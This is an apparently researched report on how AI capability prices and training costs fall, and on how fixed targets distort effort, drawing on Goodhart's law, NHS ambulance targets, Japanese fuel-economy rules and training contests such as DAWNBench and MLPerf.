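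Across six benchmarks, Epoch's estimates of how fast prices fell range from 9 to 900 times per year. The highest appears to come from four models released between May and December 2024, when the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to 12 cents. This yearly rate assumes that the seven-month fall would have continued at the same pace, and Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The estimates also depend on the method of calculation. The fall of 40 times per year comes from a line fitted through six models, whereas the first and last prices alone give about 27.

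Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measure the price of completing a whole benchmark. They multiply the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fit the equation:

log(price) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(score) + *b*₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time, and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The number *b*₂ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. For models on the cost frontier at their release, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The evidence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models, and weakest for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with 21 prices for 19 models. With models off the frontier included, the decline was nearly half as large.

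Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks how the general price level has changed, as a statistics office would. The data include 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and a capability scale that combines 64 benchmarks. Zhu compares a traditional index, which follows the price of each model over time, with a hedonic index, which estimates what a model of the same capability would have cost in different months.

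From January 2025 to July 2026, the traditional index fell by 7% per year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The average posted price rose slightly. New models were more capable but launched at similar prices, so buyers got more for their money.

| Measure | What it prices | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a set score | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
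| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a set score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |

Much of the gap must come from differences in the periods and capability levels studied. Epoch's table ends in February 2025, just after Zhu's begins. Epoch also follows only the cheapest model, while Zhu averages over the market, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above two levels of capability, its price still fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 per year.

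Even within Zhu's data, the rate of decline depends heavily on the dates chosen. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when the data first included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano respectively. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series one month later reduces the yearly decline from 40% to 35%. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported a fall of 52%, but Zhu had collected that month's prices from a different source, which accounted for most of the apparent drop.

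The estimated fall in price also depends on the capability scale. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models because their results suggested that some models had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. The estimated yearly fall was 40–59% with all ten benchmarks and 29–32% without the six, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error. A scale can therefore rank models reliably but still be a poor basis for estimating how much cheaper capability has become.

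### Price per token and price per task

The price of a task is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. This has happened with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that median token prices fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most capable models on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

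Both trends can be true because one follows the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while the other follows whichever model has the highest score. Epoch AI has argued that high running costs may therefore be temporary, since the price of any given capability soon falls. But some of the progress in top scores comes from spending more on each run. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the run constant. The effect was much smaller on mathematics and programming.

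Tokens also have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the use of Kimi K3 on programming tasks at low reasoning effort:

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input, which the model has already processed | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

These shares imply that an output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one. Halving the output would cut the cost by about 27% but the number of tokens by less than 2%. Zhu calculates an average token price by assuming three input tokens for every output token and list prices without caching discounts. For this agent, the same assumptions would overstate the average price about sixfold.

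Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task, but the answer depends on the time window:

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The method compares models within each window and produces its first result only when that window is full, so a longer window gives results later. Results from the 13-month window, which Zhu had chosen in advance, cover only four monthly changes, so the yearly rate is an extrapolation from a third of a year.

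The data are also limited because Zhu's source counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all the earlier months. The series therefore can't show whether a given model came to use fewer tokens per task over time. All three intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task finding in the paper's first version.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a much more definite estimate, that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 13 each year. According to Zhu, this estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach that level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute the estimate. Epoch's figure is the better guide for a buyer who can switch to the cheapest suitable model at any time.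 A company that stays with one model would see much less of the decline.

### Computation needed for training

Researchers can apply the same idea to training by asking how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed score in different years. One way is to collect models with known training computation *C*, release date *t* and score, and then fit an equation such as:

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*) + *g* × *t*

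The score improves by *b* with ten times the computation, and by *g* in a year with the computation unchanged. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore falls by a factor of 10^(*g*/*b*) per year. This factor is the estimate of algorithmic progress, which covers every improvement except more or better hardware.

Estimates can differ widely because *b* and *g* are hard to separate. Developers have used more computation nearly every year, so newer models tend also to be the ones with more training. In an invented example, computation grows fourfold each year and the logit of the score rises by 1.1. Two explanations fit equally well:

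| Effect of ten times the computation (*b*) | Gain due to computation | Gain due to algorithms (*g*) | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 40 times |

Halving *b* turns a threefold improvement into a fortyfold one, even with the same scores. To choose between the explanations, researchers need models of different sizes trained with the same methods at about the same time.

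The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which models are compared. The first model to reach a score is often large and inefficient, so comparing it with the smallest later model that matches it gives a fast rate. Some of those later models were trained on the output of larger ones, and the estimate leaves out the resources used to train the larger models. The rate also depends on the score chosen. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

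Progress in training models can differ from progress in running them. When developers scale a model in the usual way, its size grows with roughly the square root of its training computation. If training took a ninth of the computation, the model would be a third of the size and need about a third of the computation per token. But a developer can also train a small model for much longer than usual. Each answer then takes less computation and the training takes more, so an estimate based only on running the model would count this as progress even if the total computation went up.

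### Model, hardware and seller

A lower price per task may come from a better model, a better chip or a seller who accepts less profit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these three causes. Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so they assumed that competition keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. They divided the price decline for these models by the decline in hardware prices, and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3 times per year. They estimated the effect of competition from the faster price decline for closed models.

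The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption about open-weight prices. If sellers of these models cut their profits or sold at a loss to win customers, the method would count the discount as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues also include better training data in their definition of algorithms.

They describe their result as similar to the 3.1-fold gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to models. But that gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold per year, and it reflects rising accuracy rather than a lower cost for the same accuracy. The two figures therefore provide little support for each other.

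The effect of hardware is easiest to isolate by running one model on several chips, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did with the B200 and the M4 Max. Counting a chip's arithmetic operations does not fully measure this effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The seller's part of the price is harder to observe because companies rarely publish their costs or the discounts they give large customers. Buyers who compare Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6 Astra on desktop tasks can see which is the better deal, but not which uses less computation or energy.

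## Why does a target level change what engineers work on?

When engineers are rewarded for reaching a target score, they have a reason to reach it with the least effort, and the easiest way to gain points often adds little ability. Once they reach the target, they get no reward for improving further. Economists and social scientists described both problems long before AI benchmarks had much influence. Some of the best evidence comes from public services and car design, where researchers have compared what people did with and without a target.

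### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For example, the money supply and inflation may have moved together for years. If a government then starts controlling the money supply to hold down inflation, banks and borrowers change what they do, and the money supply and inflation may no longer move together.

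According to Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a government judges schools by exam results, Goodhart's law implies that the results will become a worse guide to what pupils know. Under Campbell's law, the teaching itself may also get worse.

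The best-known version comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is more absolute than Goodhart's version, which describes only a tendency, and Campbell's, which describes damage that grows with use. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose some accuracy when it becomes a target and still be useful.

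The harm a target does depends partly on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing a measure too far does not help the real goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. The more common these large gaps are, the more likely a top score is to reflect one rather than success at the goal.

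### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. For a programming benchmark, the goal might be the ability to write useful software, and the measure is the share of test problems solved.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right, and tests them on 100 questions. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%, and on 100 new questions it will probably score about 80%. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four types to overcome, because people can estimate the noise and discount high scores accordingly.

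Extremal Goodhart arises when scores move outside the range in which people checked the measure. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can have a similar effect. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Up to 95%, a higher score generally means more correct answers, but a system that scores 99% must have reproduced at least four-fifths of the mistakes. This sudden change in what a higher score means makes this kind of failure harder to anticipate than noise.

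In causal Goodhart, someone changes something that usually accompanies ability but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to score long answers higher. If a benchmark uses such a grader, a developer can raise the score by training a model to write more, even if its answers contain no more information.

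Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from the tester's. For example, the tester wants to know how well a model can program, but the company that built the model wants a high score to attract customers, so it might train the model on leaked test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

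The four problems often occur together. Noise and extreme scores can mislead a buyer who picks the system with the highest score, even if no developer has tried to beat the benchmark. A published target adds the other two, because it gives developers a reason to work on the score itself.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where a measure will fail without an exact mathematical description of the gap between the measure and the goal. Their paper is about training general-purpose AI, but a tester who wants to set a target level just below that point faces the same difficulty.

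### Rewarding one task among several

In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary splits her week equally between raising a benchmark score and fixing rare failures that the benchmark doesn't detect. If the company starts paying a bonus for each point, an hour spent on the score earns her more than an hour spent on rare failures, so she moves hours to the score. The larger the bonus, the more hours she moves. This can happen even if she is hardworking and honest, and the product may get worse while its score rises.

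Measuring more of the work may not solve the problem. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites Holmström and Milgrom for the conclusion that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones can prevent serious distortion. A few good measures leave much of the work uncounted, and people can raise their scores on poor measures without working better. If the unmeasured work matters a lot, a smaller bonus, or none, may give better results.

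### The cheapest way to reach a target

An invented model shows how the target affects the balance between real improvement and benchmark-specific tuning, which is work that raises a benchmark score without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Engineers spend *g* units of effort on general ability and *s* units on tuning. Their score is:

score = *g* + 4√*s*

Each unit of effort on general ability adds one point. The first unit of tuning adds four points, but the next three units together add only four more. The engineers want to reach a given target with the least total effort, *g* + *s*.

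A small increase in tuning adds 2/√*s* points per unit of effort, which is more than one point as long as *s* is below 4. The engineers therefore tune until *s* reaches 4 and then switch to general ability.

| Target | General ability, *g* | Tuning, *s* | Total effort | Share of score from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 50% |

At a target of 8, the engineers do no general work. Every point above 8 has to come from real ability, so a higher target makes the score a better guide to what the system can do.

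This result assumes that every point of ability takes the same effort. Suppose instead that *g* points of ability take *g*²/8 units of effort, so each point takes more than the last. The next point then takes *g*/4 units if it comes from ability and √*s*/2 if it comes from tuning. Total effort is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when *s* = *g*²/4.

| Target | Points from ability, *g* | Effort on ability, *g*²/8 | Tuning, *s* | Total effort | Share of score from tuning |
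|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 24 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 67% |

Doubling the target now doubles the system's ability but quadruples the tuning, and the same share of the score comes from tuning as before. Which version is more realistic depends on how quickly each kind of work gets harder, which can change as a field matures.

A cost-to-level measure rewards this minimization directly, because it records the resources used to reach the target. Suppose two teams both score 12 in the first version of the model. One uses 12 units on general ability and none on tuning, and the other uses 4 on each. They would tie if ranked by score alone, but ranking them by resources used puts the second team ahead, with 8 units against 12, although its system has only a third of the general ability. A contest with a fixed budget would also reward the four units of tuning, but it would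 give neither team a reason to stop at 12.

The incentive is worse if the measure counts effort on general ability but not the time engineers spend adjusting a system to the test. A team can then reach 12 with 9 units of tuning, or 16 with 16 units, and its recorded resource use is zero either way. As long as the team has enough time for tuning, raising the target no longer forces it to build any general ability. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar gap because its action count leaves out any practice on similar games before the test.

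### Stopping, holding back and neglect

Bevan and Hood describe three effects of targets that were familiar from Soviet industry, where planners set production targets for state enterprises for about 60 years.

People who have passed a target may stop trying to improve, or even let their results get worse. Those below it try harder, so results cluster around the target. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect. Training contests that set a fixed accuracy target, such as DAWNBench, give entrants the same reason to stop improving accuracy once they reach it.

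People may also hold back so that the next target stays low, which is known as the ratchet effect. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a manager who far exceeded the plan would face a much harder one the next year. In 1958, the economist Alec Nove wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

Third, people neglect whatever the target leaves out. Soviet factories were notorious for poor quality because planners found quantity much easier to measure than quality. Holmström and Milgrom's model explains why this can happen even when workers care about quality.

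Reducing one of these effects can make another worse. Giving everyone the same target lets the best performers relax, but basing each target on past results gives them a reason to hide what they can do. Holding back is probably less common among AI companies than it was in Soviet factories, because a company that reports a low score may immediately lose customers to its rivals.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

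In 1996, the British government set a target for ambulance services in England to reach 75% of category A calls within eight minutes. These are the most urgent calls, for conditions that may be immediately life-threatening. Few services met the target at first. From 2002, the target was a key part of the government's star ratings, which gave between zero and three stars to each of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run local hospitals and ambulances. Newspapers published the ratings, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job.

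Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of England's ambulance trusts (32 in the first year, 31 afterwards) met various standards.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
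| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in rural areas (minor target until 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

Trusts improved greatly on the key target and hardly at all on the standard that had no target. The number of trusts meeting the minor target was falling even before the government dropped it. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, although better management could in principle have improved all three.

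Bevan and Hood also found that trusts aimed to reach the 75% target but not to exceed it. There were strong allegations that some had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more patients in time. People in rural areas would then have waited longer while the trust's overall result improved.

Clinical evidence suggested that meeting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year. But patients benefit from a quicker response on either side of eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of cardiac arrests in Scotland in which crews arrived within 14 minutes and 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within five. Responding faster than eight minutes therefore saves more lives, but it earned no extra credit under the target.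 Inspectors often heard that a response one second late counted as a failure even if the crew saved the patient.

Years later, ambulance controllers were still working around the limit. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, they sent several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time, then called back one in four vehicles before they got there. No target covered patients who did not need immediate help, and they sometimes waited several hours.

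Some trusts changed their recorded response times instead of responding faster. If crews drive as fast as they can, a chart of response times should decline fairly smoothly after its peak. Some trusts' charts had a spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop just after. To check whether this could be chance, inspectors used the number of calls in each part of the eighth minute to predict how many there should be in the ninth. In most of the suspicious cases, the actual number was outside the range chance would explain. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of trusts had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight.

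Trusts could also influence which calls counted. Each trust decided which emergency calls were immediately life-threatening (category A), and the share ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers changed a call's category to suit the response time. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, so much of the variation may reflect vague definitions rather than cheating.

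Hospitals had similar problems with waiting-time targets. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff records show that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care, so the star rating was a very poor measure of that care.

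There is less evidence of holding back. Bevan and Hood cite one study that found clear ratchet effects in the NHS's cost targets in the 1990s. In Wales, by contrast, when the ambulance service failed to reach 75% of category A calls in time, the government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules set lower targets for heavier cars. The targets fall in steps, so a small increase in weight can lower a car's target by a large amount. Under the rules for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometers per liter. At 1,520 kg, the target was 10.5, or 19% lower. A manufacturer could therefore get closer to compliance by improving a car's engine or by making the car slightly heavier.

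Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. To estimate how many models manufacturers would have built at each weight without the steps, they drew a smooth curve through the numbers of models at other weights. They found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. They estimate that the rules led manufacturers to make about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

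The 2009 rule change makes this explanation especially convincing. The government introduced new steps at different weights, and the clusters of models moved to them. Even if customers happened to like cars of 1,520 kg, a change in their taste would not explain why the clusters moved when the rules changed.

The added weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars use more fuel. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the additional deaths at about $1 billion per year. The figure is rough, partly because it assumes that the heavier models made up 10% of sales, but the study counted models rather than cars sold.

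Weight-based targets had a purpose, however, because a single target for every car would be easy for small cars to meet and very expensive for large ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient overall than a single target, even after allowing for the added weight, as long as manufacturers could not trade credits. If companies that beat a single target could sell their surplus credits to others, the single target was better. A benchmark that sets an easier target for small AI models may be fairer in the same way, but it also gives developers a reason to design models that only just qualify as small.

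Japan's way of setting new standards could also encourage manufacturers to hold back more efficient cars. The government started from the most efficient car on sale in each weight class, excluding those with alternative engines, and required a percentage improvement on it. A manufacturer that built an exceptionally efficient car could therefore make its own next target harder to meet. Ito and Sallee do not report that any company delayed a more efficient car for this reason.

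European rules gave manufacturers a different shortcut. Regulators judged fuel use in a laboratory test, and new cars came to use considerably more fuel on the road than in the test. Some gap is unavoidable because no test reproduces every kind of driving, but it widened as emission limits became stricter, which suggests that manufacturers were improving their test results faster than their cars.

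### Real improvements under targets

Targets can still produce large, real improvements. Bevan and Hamblin report an estimate that corrections to response times would have improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. At the trusts with the largest rises, most of the gain therefore came from something other than these corrections, although the vague definition of category A makes the gain's exact size uncertain.

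Some trusts clearly changed how they worked. After London's ambulance service introduced an improvement plan, it raised the share of category A calls it reached in time from 40% to 75%. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and equipment and matched staffing to demand. These changes resemble the work on general ability in the model, because they should help patients whether or not anyone is measuring.

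A comparison with Wales and Scotland supports the same conclusion. Both had the same eight-minute target but no published star ratings, though Scotland planned to meet the target several years later. Ambulances in both countries reached less than 60% of category A calls in time. Higher spending does not explain England's lead over Wales, because the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England and performed worse. But Wales also had old ambulances and inflexible working hours, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the ratings.

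Hospital waiting times followed a similar pattern. By March 2003, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, according to official figures. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. An account of Bevan's research by LSE, his university, says that funding and goals remained broadly similar across the four countries.

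Patient surveys also suggest that English hospitals improved, but by less than the official figures indicate. Officially, the share of emergency patients who spent four hours or less in the department rose from 77% in 2002 to 94.7% in spring 2004. In the surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose only from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The periods don't match exactly, but the eight-point gain in the surveys is hard to attribute to altered hospital records.

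Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure nobody has reason to manipulate probably won't motivate anyone to improve. They would keep strong incentives but build in checks against gaming from the start. An ambulance service, for example, could record how often crews restart a patient's heart as well as their response times. If response times fell but crews didn't restart hearts more often, inspectors would have reason to look more closely.

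Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some details of the assessment secret until it is over. Drivers may know where speed cameras are, for example, but not which ones are switched on. They also recommend independent audits of the data and unannounced visits. The ambulance ratings had no systematic audit, even though trusts supplied much of the data themselves. Inspectors named the Wiltshire trust in 2003 as one of the worst offenders for altering times. Between April 2005 and July 2006, its control room staff changed the response times of nearly 600 more category A calls.

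## What happened when training contests fixed an accuracy to reach?

Engineers made training about 10 times faster in one contest and about 35 times faster in another, and most of the gain seems to have come from real improvements. Tests showed little sign that the fastest models had merely adapted to the contest's data. Most of the shortcuts used resources left out of the measured time, such as preparation before the start, extra processors and failed runs. No contest rewarded accuracy above the target, so engineers who found a way to train a better model usually used it to finish sooner.

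The four contests discussed here measure time-to-accuracy, the time a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. DAWNBench, which Stanford University ran in 2017 and 2018, was the first with many entrants. MLPerf Training, AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun followed.

### DAWNBench

Earlier training benchmarks mostly measured throughput, such as the number of images a system processes per second. Engineers can raise throughput by using larger batches, which keep the processors busier. But a network adjusts its parameters once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer adjustments in each pass through the data. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* describes an experiment in which larger batches raised a small image classifier's throughput but lowered its final accuracy, so a contest based on throughput would have rewarded the less accurate model.

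Speedups can also combine badly, which throughput doesn't measure. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* gives the example of stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training and should make training 1.25 times as fast. Using four processors instead of one should make it four times as fast, so the two together should make it five times as fast. But with the larger batches that keep four processors busy, the network never reached the target accuracy. With the original batch size, it reached the target only 1.62 times as fast as before.

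DAWNBench therefore timed training from the start until the network reached a fixed accuracy on images it had not trained on. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, the target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label had to be among the network's five best guesses for 93% of images. By April 2018, Google, Intel, the research group fast.ai and others had submitted entries that took less than 30 minutes, and later entries took less than three minutes.

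In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) reran the leading entries to check how reliable they were. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the images, so two runs of the same program take different times. The variation was at most about 12% of the average time, which is small enough to distinguish two systems when one is twice as fast as the other.

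Two of fast.ai's entries didn't always reach the target of 93% accuracy. One reached it in four of five runs and the other in three of five. Both used progressive resizing, which saves time by starting training on small versions of the images, and Coleman and colleagues suspect this made the results less reliable. The time of a successful run doesn't include any failed runs before it. If a failed run takes as long as a successful one, reaching 93% with the less reliable entry would take, on average, 1.67 times as long as a single run.

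Coleman and colleagues also checked whether entrants had adapted their models to the contest's test images by trying many settings and keeping whichever scored best. They collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr and compared the contest's models with standard ones on them.

| Model | Top-5 accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 (small) | 89.5% |
| Standard ResNet-50 (medium) | 92.2% |
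| Standard ResNet-152 (large) | 93.2% |
| Contest ResNet-50, trained on a Google TPU chip | 92.6% |
| Contest ResNet-50, four fast.ai entries | 91.3% to 91.9% |
| Contest AmoebaNet-D, trained on a Google TPU chip | 91.3% |

The contest models scored within a percentage point of the standard ResNet-50. With 2,864 images, each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so no single gap is convincing evidence of a difference. But five of the six contest models scored below the standard one, so a small real loss is possible. The new images may also have been easier than ImageNet's, because people checked only the five most relevant search results for each label.

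Models from MLPerf did as well on new data as the reference versions. Two translation systems trained more than 50 times as fast as those versions, and both scored slightly higher on sentences from a later year.

Another test checked whether a contest model had learned features that were useful for other tasks. The organizers froze most of one ImageNet entry and retrained only its last layer, a common way to adapt a network to a new task. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* reports that the retrained model did nearly as well as a standard model at telling cats from dogs and at identifying butterflies. It was 1.87% worse on Birds-200, the hardest of the three tasks. The organizers concluded that fast-trained models generalize as well as others. That conclusion is generous, because the only clear loss was on the task that requires the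 finest distinctions. However, a test of one model on three tasks is also only weak evidence that fast training does harm.

The organizers found a much clearer effect when they changed the target to 91% or 92% accuracy. Models trained on schedules they wrote to reach those targets as fast as possible could fail to reach higher accuracy. A schedule controls the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network. Reducing it early usually raises accuracy quickly, but the later adjustments are then too small to add much.

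These schedules show what a lower target would have rewarded, not what entrants did. Entries built for 93% could have the same problem, much as Dehghani and colleagues warned about MLPerf. The tests on new images are good evidence that entrants didn't overfit to the original test images, but they can't measure improvements that entrants had no reason to make, because they compare the entries with a standard model of about the same accuracy.

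### MLPerf Training

DAWNBench let entrants change almost anything, so a record could come from a faster chip or a better training method. Its organizers joined a group of companies and universities to create MLPerf, which separates the two. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a closed division, in which everyone trains a mathematically equivalent model, and an open division, in which entrants may change the model and the training method but must use the same data and measure of quality.

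The organizers set each target by training a reference version of the model. They chose levels close to the best known results, but slightly below some of them, so that different software could reach the target consistently. They rejected lower targets, which would have made the contest cheaper to enter, because some shortcuts damage accuracy only late in training and because accuracy varies more from run to run early on.

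Entrants in MLPerf's closed division may adjust only a short list of settings, such as the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. Trying many settings takes a lot of computation, which MLPerf does not time, so unrestricted tuning would favor rich companies. After the deadline, entrants can see one another's settings and may resubmit with a rival's, as long as they change nothing else. In the first two rounds, several entrants improved their results this way. Borrowing makes private tuning less valuable, because competitors can use the best settings without searching for them.

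MLPerf requires five runs for image tasks and ten for the others. It drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, so a single lucky run can't set a record.

MLPerf leaves out of the measured time the steps of starting the machines and converting the data to a convenient format, and its 2019 rules also exclude up to 20 minutes for building the model. Companies train on far more data than the benchmark contains, so these steps would normally be a small part of their total time. Because entrants could improve their results by moving other work into the untimed period, MLPerf forbids them to do any data processing there that belongs to training. For systems in its "available" category, it also requires software that the supplier supports for general use, to discourage engineering for the benchmark alone.

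Between MLPerf's first two rounds, six months apart, the best training time on 16 chips improved by a factor of 1.3 on average, even though MLPerf had raised several targets, including the one for image classification, from 74.9% to 75.9%. Some of the gain came from a rule change that allowed a better optimizer for large batches. Mattson and colleagues believe that much of the gain came from software improvements that ordinary users also received.

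Over the same period, the number of chips used for the fastest results grew by a factor of 5.5 on average. Time-to-accuracy doesn't account for the number of chips, so adding more can improve a result even when they are used wastefully. In one comparison by Coleman and colleagues, 24 servers trained a translation model only 3.6 times as fast as one server did, so the faster result used 6.7 times as much server time. MLPerf publishes the size of each system next to its time, so readers can take this into account.

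The effect is still visible in version 6.0, which MLCommons (2026), the organization that now runs MLPerf, announced in June 2026. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 of its processors reached the target for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, in 2.02 minutes. That is about 276 processor-hours, far too little to train such a model from scratch. The time therefore measures how quickly the hardware completes the benchmark's part of the training, not a full training run.

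### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons contest, holds the hardware, models and data fixed and compares only the training algorithms. Its two divisions limit tuning differently. In one, entrants submit a range of settings, the organizers try five combinations from it, and the fastest successful one counts. In the other, the algorithm has to find good settings without outside tuning, and the time this takes counts as part of its training time. AlgoPerf also tests the algorithms on altered versions of its tasks that entrants don't see in advance.

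In the 2024 results, an entry based on the Shampoo optimizer won the first division, reaching the targets about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not need a learning-rate schedule planned for a particular training length, won the second. These gains are much smaller than DAWNBench's, partly because entrants could not add processors or change the model. They are also better evidence that an algorithm is generally useful, because the same method had to work on several kinds of task.

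### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's rules and records from February 2025, gives the target as a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 3.28 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

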